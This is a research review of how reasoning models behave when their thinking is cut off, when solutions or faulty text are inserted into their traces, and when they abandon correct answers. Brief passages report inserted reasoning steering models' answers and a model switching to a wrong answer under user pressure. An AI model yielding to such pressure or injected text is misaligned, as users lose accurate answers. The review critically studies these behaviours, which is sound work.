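On GSM8K, QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy and used only 13% fewer tokens, so it probably resumed thinking on most questions. With the template used by Zhu and colleagues, it scored about 54% on the same benchmark and averaged about 1,041 tokens. Those numbers are based on their counts and group figures, because the overall averages they report (53.28% and 999 tokens) don't match their counts. The accuracies in the two papers differ by about 40 points, even though QwQ-32B's thinking phase was closed in advance in both experiments.

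The most likely reason is the line about the answer's format. If QwQ-32B starts its response with "The final answer is", it has to give a number without any working, which fits the average of 35 tokens for a direct answer. Liu and colleagues' template has no such line, and with an empty thinking phase their distilled model wrote 223 tokens per GSM8K question and got 89.7% right. A short worked solution is evidently enough for most of these questions, so the lack of a thinking phase can't by itself explain a score of 38%.

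The wording between the tags may also matter. An empty thinking phase may be a weaker cue to answer than "I think I have finished thinking," which states that the thinking has already happened. The misplaced end-of-turn marker in Liu and colleagues' layout could also have prompted QwQ-32B to start again.

Sampling could have widened the gap. Zhu and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the model started with the fixed phrase whenever it favoured that phrase even slightly. Liu and colleagues also describe their decoding as greedy, but they report a temperature of 0.7, at which the software normally draws tokens at random. If it did so here, QwQ-32B would sometimes have started with working even when a direct answer was more probable.

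The 4-bit compression that Liu and colleagues applied tends to lower accuracy, so it probably doesn't explain their higher score. But the two set-ups also differ in other ways, because even with normal thinking QwQ-32B used about 5,200 tokens per GSM8K question in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 1,791 in Liu and colleagues'. Neither group changed these factors one at a time. Running QwQ-32B with and without the format line would take little compute and would show how much of the gap the line explains.

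### Renewed thinking in distilled models

The AIME results also conflict with the idea that distilled models stop thinking at the closing tag. With an empty thinking phase, the 32-billion-parameter model used only 9% fewer tokens, and the 14-billion-parameter model hardly any fewer (8,215 instead of 8,273). The models may have resumed thinking, or some responses may have looped until they reached the 30,000-token limit. Average lengths aren't enough to tell which happened.

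Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *When to Continue Thinking*. They used Ma and colleagues' sentence and ran their main experiments on distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. What they call "Continue-Thinking" occurred in 42.6% of responses on AIME 2024, 22.2% on AMC 2023, 19.7% on OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems) and 9.4% on MATH500. This shows that distilled models can resume thinking after a closing tag, and that they do so more often on hard benchmarks. These percentages aren't comparable with counts of closing tags, because Zhang and colleagues describe the behaviour by phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let us think step by step", and the last of these could also introduce an ordinary worked solution.

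They see renewed thinking as self-recovery, in which the model supplies reasoning that the template had removed. To test its importance, they deleted the responses that contained it and recalculated pass@256. On AIME, the score fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. That drop overstates how much renewed thinking helped, because deleting over 40% of the responses also left fewer attempts per problem, which by itself lowers pass@k.

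Models also didn't resume thinking often enough to keep single-attempt accuracy from falling. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model that had received further reinforcement learning scored 56.0% on AIME with normal thinking and 27.7% with the template that closes the thinking phase in advance.

Some renewed thinking was unnecessary, and some was harmful. Asked which shape the equation *z* = *c* describes in cylindrical coordinates, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that it was a plane, then wrote "Wait, I need to recalibrate my approach" and worked through the problem again to the same answer. QwQ-32B was asked how many five-person subcommittees could be formed from 8 Republicans and 6 Democrats with at least one member of each party. It correctly subtracted the one-party groups from the total and got 1,940. It then checked this by adding up the possible party splits, but mistakenly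 included the 56 all-Republican groups and changed its correct answer to 1,996.

Zhang and colleagues then trained both distilled models by reinforcement learning with the template in place. They rewarded correct answers and penalised length only when accuracy on a group of samples was high enough. After this training, the models resumed thinking in about 81% of AIME responses but no more than 2.6% of GSM8K responses. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% on AIME.

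### Interruptions partway through a trace

A model that has done no thinking has a good reason to start, but in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested models that had already done part of the work. They let each model write a full trace, cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a closing tag and had the model continue. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2.

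Later interruptions generally lead to more accurate answers. After early interruptions on AIME and on programming problems, the models often carried on reasoning in the answer, and some answers were up to ten times as long as those after a complete trace. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". A graph of accuracy against thinking tokens leaves out this reasoning, so it can understate how many tokens an interrupted model uses. But an answer is usually much shorter than its trace, so even one ten times the normal length may contain fewer tokens than the thinking it replaced.

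Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter interruption, inserting the start of the answer after the closing tag. For mathematics this was the box that holds the final result, and for programming it was the marker that opens a block of code. On mathematics problems, responses got shorter and less accurate. On programming problems, the stricter version made little difference because the models often kept reasoning in code comments. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the models could reason at length and still follow the required format.

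The smallest model Wu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave its answer in the box and then wrote out reasoning for it. They suggest that training to write chains of thought still strongly influences the model's output after it has answered. The reasoning came too late to improve the answer, so a need for more working can't explain it. This is some of the clearest evidence here for a learned habit, but they report it for only one small model.

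Wu and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they left the thinking phase open and inserted a request to answer faster into the trace. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less afterwards, while Magistral changed little. On hard problems, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes ended their thinking almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and count a case if the model closes its thinking after using less than 1% of its remaining token limit. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and panic accounted for much of the loss.

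### Whether reopening counts as disobedience

Several researchers describe renewed thinking as a failure to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues call their template a "save-thinking" instruction and write that QwQ-32B often reasons even when told to skip to the answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes their result in similar terms. Wu and colleagues also describe reasoning leakage as a failure to follow the user's instructions.

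But in Zhu and colleagues' template, the user never asks the model to stop thinking. The user only asks for certain words just before the final answer, so a response that reasons for 3,500 tokens and ends with "The final answer is 540" complies. The statement that the thinking is finished appears in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. When QwQ-32B goes on to think, it contradicts a statement attributed to itself. That statement is also false, because no thinking has taken place, and this is a good reason to ignore it.

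Even a cooperative model may not recognise the template's purpose, however obvious it seems, unless it saw a similar format with a clear meaning in training. Qwen3's developers provided this training for its hard switch, teaching the model to answer directly when the template turns thinking off. QwQ-32B has no such mode, so the template may be unfamiliar to it.

A model can treat a passage differently depending on who appears to have written it. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues inserted corrections to the problem into the trace, after a system message had warned the model to expect them. Models often doubted the corrections and continued with the original version. When the researchers added a few sentences in the model's voice saying it had checked that the update came from the user, this failure disappeared on GSM8K and MATH500. Words in the model's own turn can therefore strongly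 affect what it does next, but this is different from the model obeying a user.

These experiments are better evidence of habit than of disobedience. They show that both distilled and RL-trained models often keep reasoning after a closing tag, particularly on hard problems. They don't support the "compulsion" that Hu and colleagues describe in their survey, since QwQ-32B answered 72% of GSM8K questions directly even though it would have done much better by thinking. A test of disobedience would need both a closed thinking phase and an explicit user request to answer directly. Ma and colleagues included both in their prompts, but they tested distilled models. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report using both with QwQ-32B.

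## Experiments that hand the model the correct answer

When an experimenter closes the thinking phase in advance, the model often has no solution to work from, which gives it a reason to start thinking. Supplying the whole solution removes that reason. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave models whole solutions to problems from AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues base their statement that reasoning models discard correct answers on this study.

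They started from ordinary traces and split each one wherever the model had written "Wait" or "Alternatively", treating each piece as one thought. They then rebuilt the trace in many versions, the first with none of the model's thoughts, the next with one, and so on up to the full trace. At the end of each version they added the correct solution, with its reasoning and final answer. In their notation, the input is

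$$P_t = R_{[:t]} \oplus V \oplus Y,$$

where $R_{[:t]}$ is the system prompt, the problem and the first $t$ thoughts, $Y$ is the solution, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces. $V$ is a short lead-in that makes the solution look like the model's own writing. It is "Alternatively," in every version except the first, which has an opening think tag and "Okay, so". The model continued from there with no further guidance, and the researchers counted the tokens it wrote.

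They used three models: two distilled from R1, based on Llama (70 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion), and DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small RL-trained model. All three often kept reasoning after being given the solution, and how long they continued depended heavily on the problem. On four problems, the Llama model needed fewer than 2,000 further tokens to give the correct answer. On the others it wrote far more, even when it eventually accepted the solution.

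Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues saw a model consistently accept the solution only twice. In the case they describe, DeepScaleR did so once the trace contained 17 of its own thoughts, and its continuations became short and similar in length. They suggest it may have needed that much reasoning to understand what it was reading. On another problem, the same model almost always ended with a wrong answer.

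The hardest case was problem 15 of the year's second exam, where no model confidently reached the correct answer, 315, even with the solution in its trace. One continuation returned to 315 nearly 3,000 tokens later, with the comment that "the initial calculation of 315 might be correct" given the time available. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues call this resignation. This differs from discarding the answer, and scoring only the final answer would count it as a success.

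The paper reports average lengths per problem but not how often each model rejected the solution, so "often" could cover a wide range of rates. The token counts also don't separate checking the solution from rejecting it. The abstract mentions three models and a figure caption mentions four. All the problems come from one mathematics contest, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards. Nobody told the models that a correct solution would appear or that they should accept it.

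### How the solution looked in the trace

In a reasoning trace, "Alternatively" usually introduces an approach that the model hasn't committed to. A solution inserted after 17 abandoned attempts therefore looks like another attempt. The researchers disguised the solution as the model's own work, so nothing shows that it came from a more reliable source.

The solution may also have been unlike the text that normally comes before a closing tag, because reference solutions are usually much terser than the traces the distilled models learned from. If the training data rarely had a closing tag right after such a passage, the model would probably keep reasoning whether or not it could follow the solution.

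*TuringSpace* (2026) found that models solving interactive CAPTCHAs also drop correct solutions they worked out themselves, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning and so reinforce irrelevant features such as length. For the two distilled models, reinforcement learning could only be an indirect cause, through R1's traces.

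### Partial solutions from stronger models

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten open models part of a stronger model's trace on math problems. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started its thinking phase with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace from R1, QwQ-32B or the largest Qwen3 model, then let it continue freely. On the problems that were hard for all ten models, no model averaged more than 9.2%. On the problems that were hard for each model individually, the averages ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%.

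Most excerpts stopped before the answer appeared, so most of these failures don't involve rejecting an answer. But 18.6% of the excerpts already contained it, and Li and Goyal report that models often failed to recognise it and followed a wrong path. They don't say how often, but their figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model imply a minimum. When this model received 80% of a trace, the excerpt contained the correct answer in 46.2% of cases, yet the model scored only 43.0%. It therefore failed despite having the answer in at least 3.2% of all cases, or about 7% of those where the excerpt contained it. The true figure is higher if the model also solved some problems whose excerpts had no answer. The other nine models scored above the share of excerpts with an answer, so the same calculation gives no minimum for them.

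Li and Goyal also tested whether continuing to think helped. On hard programming problems, they compared inserting a closing tag right after the excerpt with letting the model continue freely. The table shows the scores when the excerpt covered 80% of the stronger model's trace.

| Model | Answer at once | Free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 60.0% | 55.3% |
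| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.4% | 82.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 75.1% | 80.5% |

For the first two models, further thinking ruined more correct answers than it produced. This comparison of accuracy with and without the extra reasoning is better evidence of harm than a long continuation. In these results, answering at once was as good as or better than continuing for only three of the seven models, and the other four gained between one and five points by continuing. Li and Goyal, however, write that answering at once was as good or better for most models at the higher percentages.

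Another model's text doesn't seem to disrupt a model by itself. After reading part of another model's trace, all 15 models in the study still scored at least 98% on mathematics problems that each could already solve every time, though they could have either used the trace or ignored it. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) likewise found that a model can often continue a truncated chain of thought from a stronger model of the same family.

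Giving a model a complete trace produces a very different result from the one Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues describe. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) passed full traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones, all reasoning models. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the weaker models scored between 16% and 46% alone, and the stronger ones between 70% and 84%. With the complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.17 points of the stronger models' accuracy on average. That average covers two conditions, one with the thinking phase closed and one in which the model could keep reasoning, and accuracy approached the stronger model's level in both.

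The weaker models evidently used the answers in the traces. When they had to answer at once on AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the result. Cheng and colleagues took a majority vote over several responses, so occasional rejections could be missing from their scores, but frequent ones would have lowered them.

Several differences could explain why these models accepted the solutions they were given when the others doubted them. Cheng and colleagues supplied a trace in the usual style of a reasoning model, including the exploration and conclusion, and the receiving model had made no attempts of its own. In Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues' test, the solution usually came after a series of the model's own attempts, some of which may have pointed to another answer. Model size is a weak explanation, since both studies used small models. Size may still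 limit how far the 2026 result applies, because *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that the tendency to follow a chain's stated answer is strongest in small models. Cheng and colleagues' largest receiving model had 8 billion parameters, so their study isn't a replication on stronger models.

### Corrections from another speaker

An experimenter can also help a model openly, by giving it feedback on a wrong answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and had it explain what was wrong with each of the tested model's failed attempts. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The tested model had up to ten more attempts, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

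Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached by using all the feedback on AIME 2024, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the remaining errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed most of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. On MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, such failures made up 62.8% of errors with extended thinking and 64.6% without.

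The similarity of those two percentages counts against any explanation in which a habit of long reasoning causes the resistance. The Llama models that Jiang and colleagues tested also levelled off, even though they aren't reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues found no link between a model's initial confidence and its failure to improve, at least on multiplication problems. Some failures may reflect a lack of ability, because the model still had to work out the masked answer itself.

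Models had higher success rates on a less demanding test. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of flawed responses with and without feedback. On artificially flawed responses, feedback raised a large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On more natural data, it raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89%. Models can therefore make good use of outside corrections, though these tasks didn't require the long derivations of an AIME problem.

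### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Models sometimes override information in the question that they need to answer it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a test called ReasoningTrap from 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, each a familiar problem with a condition changed so that the usual solution no longer works. In one puzzle, someone has 12 coins and has heard a rumour that one is heavier, but the puzzle also states that all the coins are identical, which already answers the question of which coin is heavier.

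Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model considers several readings of a plain statement and drifts between them.
- **Input distrust.** The model decides that the user has made a typing or translation error. Told that a puzzle "is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", a model took the word "not" for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model uses only some of the conditions, often the last or most prominent ones.

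The table shows accuracy with and without thinking. For DeepSeek, it compares R1 with the conventional model V3.

| Model | AIME variants, without | AIME variants, with | MATH500 variants, without | MATH500 variants, with | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 30.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 23.3% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
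| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6% | 39.7% | 47.0% | 38.0% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 48.0% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Thinking lowered every score, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini on the puzzles to about 30 points for Qwen3. QwQ-32B even scored higher on the puzzles than the conventional Qwen2.5 model that Jang and colleagues paired it with (38.4% against 30.2%). Because the drop varies so much between models, it looks more like a result of how particular models were trained than a general property of long reasoning.

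Misreading explains little of the result on puzzles. According to a judge model, Qwen3-32B understood the conditions in 96% of its thinking-mode responses, but only 38% of those responses were correct. The judge only checked whether the opening paragraphs resembled a reference solution, so this is a rough measure of understanding.

The mathematics scores are less trustworthy because three of the six sample problems in the paper are faulty. One answer key accepts $x=-1$ for an equation whose denominator, $x^2-1$, is zero there. Another problem asks for the least value of $a+b$ where $b$ can be any number above 1, so none exists. A third gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of $(abc-def)/ghi$, using the digits 1 to 9 once each with the first six consecutive, but $(1\cdot5\cdot6-2\cdot3\cdot4)/(7\cdot8\cdot9)$ equals 1/84, which is smaller. Since scoring required an exact match, a model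 that reasoned carefully would lose marks on such problems.

Jang and colleagues also tried adding notes to the prompt, including a statement that the problem contained no typos. The most effective of three versions raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.6% to 42.7% on the AIME variants, almost the same as with thinking turned off, and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the MATH500 variants. There were only 34 AIME variants, so the exact gain on those is uncertain. The researchers emphasise that the rigid behaviour persisted, but a gain of this size suggests that some of the rigidity came from the model guessing what the user meant. The guess is understandable, because a near-copy of a famous problem with one odd word often does contain a mistake.

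A limit of 2,000 thinking tokens worked even better on the AIME variants, raising accuracy to 51.5%, but it cut accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Long reasoning helped Qwen3-32B solve the original problems, but it also led the model back to those familiar problems when it was given the variants.

### When a supplied answer deserves trust

Whether it is irrational to reject a correct solution depends on the information available to the model about the solution's source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a problem 10% of the time and receives a solution from a source that is right 90% of the time. The model will be right 90% of the time if it accepts the solution, but only 10% of the time if it ignores the solution and starts again.

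Now suppose it works the problem independently and gets a different answer. Let $s$ be the source's reliability and $m$ the model's own, and assume that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match. Then

$$P(\text{source right} \mid \text{answers differ}) = \frac{s(1-m)}{1-sm} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.09} \approx 89\%.$$

The chance that the model's own answer is right is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. The disagreement is almost no evidence against the source, because this model would disagree with a correct solution nine times out of ten. Under these assumptions, the model should prefer its own answer only if $m$ is greater than $s$.

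Checking a solution line by line is different from solving the problem again, and it can be worthwhile even when the source is better than the model. Suppose the check approves 95% of correct solutions and catches 60% of wrong ones, and the model uses its own attempt whenever the check rejects the solution. The table gives the resulting accuracy for a weak model that solves the problem 10% of the time and a strong one that solves it 70% of the time. These numbers are also invented.

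| Source is right | Accept without checking | Weak model checks | Strong model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 48% |

For the weak model, checking improves accuracy only if the source is right less than about 57% of the time. When the source is better than that, the model loses more by rejecting correct solutions than it gains by catching wrong ones, because its own answers are so often wrong. The strong model gains from checking any source that is right less than about 97% of the time. If the source is right only 10% of the time, the strong model would do even better to ignore the solution and use its own answer, which is right 70% of the time. These figures don't account for the extra tokens, which would favour accepting more often.

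Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues knew that their solutions were correct, so for them $s$ was 100%. But the trace presented each solution as the model's own idea, so the natural estimate of its reliability was the model's own success rate. If the model usually gets a problem wrong, it has good reason to check the solution, but little reason to reject a derivation after looking for an error and finding none. The paper's examples of long, doubtful continuations may include both reasonable checking and unjustified rejection. To show that the model was irrational, an experimenter would have to tell it where the solution came from and how reliable that source was.

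Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did state the source's reliability, though for simple choices and not for full solutions. A model chose between two latitudes for a city and then received the answer of an invented adviser with a stated accuracy. They compared the model's final confidence with the result of Bayes' rule. If a model is 75% sure of option B and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks A, its confidence in B should fall to

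$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25} \approx 56\%,$$

so it should keep its answer but with less confidence.

Gemma 3 12B, the conventional model at the centre of the study, departed from this rule in two ways. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the prompt displayed its first choice and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. It also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Kumaran and colleagues report the same tendency to keep a visible first answer in o1-preview, a reasoning model. This tendency could also have affected Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues' models, whose earlier attempts were visible in nearly every version of the trace. Comparing those versions with the one that contained no earlier thoughts would help test this, but their paper doesn't include an overall comparison.

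### Models that follow wrong insertions

Models often fail to recover from wrong text inserted into their reasoning, which suggests that they don't have a fixed habit of rejecting inserted text. Li and Goyal used mathematics problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They interrupted a model's trace with "Wait. Let me think" and a stretch of the same model's reasoning about a different problem, then let it continue. Accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 74.9%. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, but AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest mathematics scores of the 15, recovered only 33.4% of the time.

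Much of this was probably distraction. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model recovered in 21.0% of cases when Li and Goyal inserted the reasoning at the very start of its trace, and in 74.5% when they inserted it after the model's own opening paragraph, which usually restates the question. The inserted reasoning was also unrelated to the question, so the test doesn't show how often a model would accept a plausible wrong solution to the right problem. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues inserted only correct solutions, so their results don't show whether the models treated correct and incorrect ones differently.

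Other studies also found that inserted reasoning strongly influences models. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a similar test with an open thinking phase. According to Li and Goyal, models in that test tended to follow the inserted thoughts, including incorrect ones. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that injected reasoning reliably changed models' answers. Larger models seem better at resisting this influence. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they could still reach the right final answer after a corrupted trace, even when the researchers had removed the question and the models couldn't solve it again.

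Users can also push a model towards a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and found cases in which the model reached the correct option in its trace but then answered with the wrong letter that the user had pressed for. Training a model to accept any solution it is given might stop the behaviour that Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues observed, but it would probably make this kind of error more common.

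## What reasoning traces show after the right answer appears

Like the models that were given answers in the experiments, a model that solves a problem on its own reaches a point where it has the answer and could stop. Several research groups have looked for that point in ordinary traces and examined what the model did next. It may confirm its answer, abandon a right answer for a wrong one (a right-to-wrong flip), replace a wrong answer with the right one (a repair), or run out of tokens before giving a final answer.

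### Finding the first correct answer

Some researchers look for answers the model has written down. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models and had GPT-OSS-120B list every candidate answer in them. A candidate is a line that gives the quantity the question asks for or leaves only a trivial last step. A program compared each candidate with the answer key. Human checkers accepted 94% of the candidates in a sample of 100 traces. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to find the earliest step that contains the correct answer.

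*The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a simpler method that splits the trace at words such as "Wait" and takes the earliest piece containing the model's final answer. This method can't detect a flip from a right answer to a wrong one, because it looks only for the final answer.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the point at which the model could give the correct answer if it had to. They let the model finish its trace, then cut the trace after every line and added a sentence in the model's voice, "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of an answer box. If $A(t_{\le i})$ is the answer the model gives after $i$ of its $N$ lines, and $y$ is the correct answer, the minimum reasoning budget is

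$$\tau = \min\{\, i \in \{0, \dots, N\} : A(t_{\le i}) = y \,\}.$$

A budget of zero means the model can answer without thinking. Caldarella and colleagues count everything after $\tau$ as overthinking. They call it verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if the answer is wrong.

The methods give very different results. When forced to answer early, Qwen3 could first give the correct answer to AIME 2025 problems after an average of 30 of 373 lines, or 8% of the trace. In Kang and colleagues' traces, the first written candidate answer came after 52% to 83% of the tokens, depending on the model. Tu and colleagues found that the first correct answer came after a median of 32.7% of the steps for QwQ-32B and 42.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

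A correct answer can't appear before the first answer of any kind, so the last two sets of figures can't describe the same traces. One study counts tokens and the other steps, and the problems may also differ in difficulty. Kang and colleagues found that the first candidate answer comes earlier on easy problems. A judge looking for an answer it already knows may also credit the model with that answer before the model has proposed it.

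### How often models lose a correct answer

The table shows Caldarella and colleagues' results for two models on text-only questions. InternS1 is an open model built for scientific work.

| Model and test | Correct with no thinking | Correct after full trace | Flips | Lines to first correct answer | Lines in full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 28.9 | 125.5 |
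| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 29.9 | 372.5 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 30.9 | 177.1 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 144.9 | 514.2 |

The flip rate is the share of all questions on which the model could give the correct answer at some point but ended on a wrong one. Adding the flip rate to the accuracy after the full trace gives the score the model would get if someone always stopped it at the first correct answer. For Qwen3 on AIME, that score is 91.7%. The AIME percentages are all multiples of 1/12 for Qwen3 and 1/18 for InternS1, so Caldarella and colleagues may have scored only some of the 30 problems.

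Most of the experiments used five models that reason about images, on six benchmarks. A model flipped when it could give the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. The flip rate ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on questions about diagrams to over 20% for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. On average, the models ended with the right answer on 66.5% of questions and flipped on 10.1%. So when a model could give the right answer at some point, it ended with that answer 87% of the time.

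They also report that the probability of a model's answer still being correct falls to about 20% roughly 100 lines after the first correct answer. This is less alarming than it sounds because these models' traces average only 17 lines, so the 20% must come from a small number of very long traces, probably on the hardest questions.

Some flips may not involve a real loss, because a forced answer can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model made an independent blind guess after each of 373 lines, it would hit the right number at least once with probability

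$$1 - 0.999^{373} \approx 31\%.$$

Luck could explain some of the 33%, because forced answers from one trace, though far from independent, are better than blind guesses. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that wavers between them can easily give the right one at some point. These rates count even a single correct answer, while a stricter measure would require the correct answer to hold for several lines in a row.

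Caldarella and colleagues compare answer formats to argue that flips are not just luck. On the image benchmarks, 11% of the multiple-choice questions that a model could answer at some point ended in a flip, compared with 24% of the free-form ones. If flips came from random guessing, they would expect at least as many on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. They suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting. The comparison is useful, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty. They report the same pattern in the text-only tests, where the comparison is between AIME, which is free-form, and GPQA, which is multiple-choice.

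A judge model also examined 4,842 flips on the image benchmarks, comparing the last point at which the answer was correct with the end of the trace. Most flips came from misreading the picture or from errors classed as "logical". Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, although its own explanation was that herring would increase. The judge had to assign every flip to one of three types of error, none of which covered a correct answer that had only been a guess.

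### Repairs and the net value of continuing

Stopping every trace at its first correct answer removes all flips and loses no repairs, but it takes an answer key. Any practical rule will also stop some traces while the answer is still wrong. Suppose a share $a$ of first answers is right, and the model goes on to flip a share $f$ of these and to repair a share $r$ of the wrong ones. Continuing then changes accuracy by

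$$(1-a)\,r - a f.$$

If 80% of a model's first answers are right, correcting 20% of the wrong ones raises accuracy by 4 points, but changing 5% of the right ones to wrong answers cancels that gain. A model that is usually right the first time therefore benefits from continuing only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is well above the share of right answers it spoils.

In Kang and colleagues' traces, models changed wrong answers to right ones slightly more often than the reverse. Over 90% of the time, the next candidate answer either repeated the previous one or was equally correct, and changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of transitions. Final accuracy was still 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher than that of the first candidate. The models used between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens to achieve this gain.

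The 2% figure understates how often models repair wrong answers, because most transitions start from a correct answer. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. It got 5.6% of MATH500 problems wrong, compared with 2.6% after a full trace, so continuing removed about half of its errors. On AIME 2025, continuing reduced errors from 35.0% to 29.2%, or by about a sixth. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the small detector model that decided when to stop may have sometimes interrupted Qwen3-8B before it had a real candidate answer. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, more than any gain in the trace analysis, which suggests that this happened.

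### Whether stopping sooner prevents the harm

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* shows that how much continuing to reason helps depends on how a model searches. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into sub-thoughts, each a complete attempt with its own answer, and to label how each related to earlier ones. They drew a graph of the answers each model reached and combined the graphs for similar questions.

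Traces with at least three different answers showed two patterns. Qwen3-235B was an "Explorer", which could find the correct answer at almost any stage and then leave it to try alternatives. Most other models, including Qwen3-32B, showed "Late Landing". Their early answers were seldom right, and they reached the correct one near the end, then verified it repeatedly.

The table below compares several stopping rules. The two large Qwen3 models worked on date problems that require counting over hundreds or thousands of days.

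| Model and test | Stopping point | Accuracy if stopped | Accuracy after full trace | Net effect of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | First candidate answer | 80.9% | 84.7% | +3.8 |
| Image models, average | Forced answer unchanged for 5 lines | 64.3% | 66.5% | +2.2 |
| Image models, average | Forced answer unchanged for 2 lines | 63.2% | 66.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, dates | Eighth sub-thought | 63.3% | 52.9% | −10.4 |
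| Qwen3-235B, dates | Two verifications in a row | 62.2% | 52.9% | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, dates | Eighth sub-thought | 84.8% | 83.8% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, dates | Two verifications in a row | 68.9% | 83.8% | +14.9 |

The researchers chose the eighth sub-thought after seeing how accuracy changed along the trace, so that result also depends on the answer key. Stopping after two verifications, which doesn't depend on the key, raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by more than nine points and halved its output. This is strong evidence that the model's later thinking did more harm than good on these problems. The same rule lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by almost 15 points. Waiting for a third verification brought it back to 80.2%, so the model had often confirmed a wrong answer twice before correcting it.

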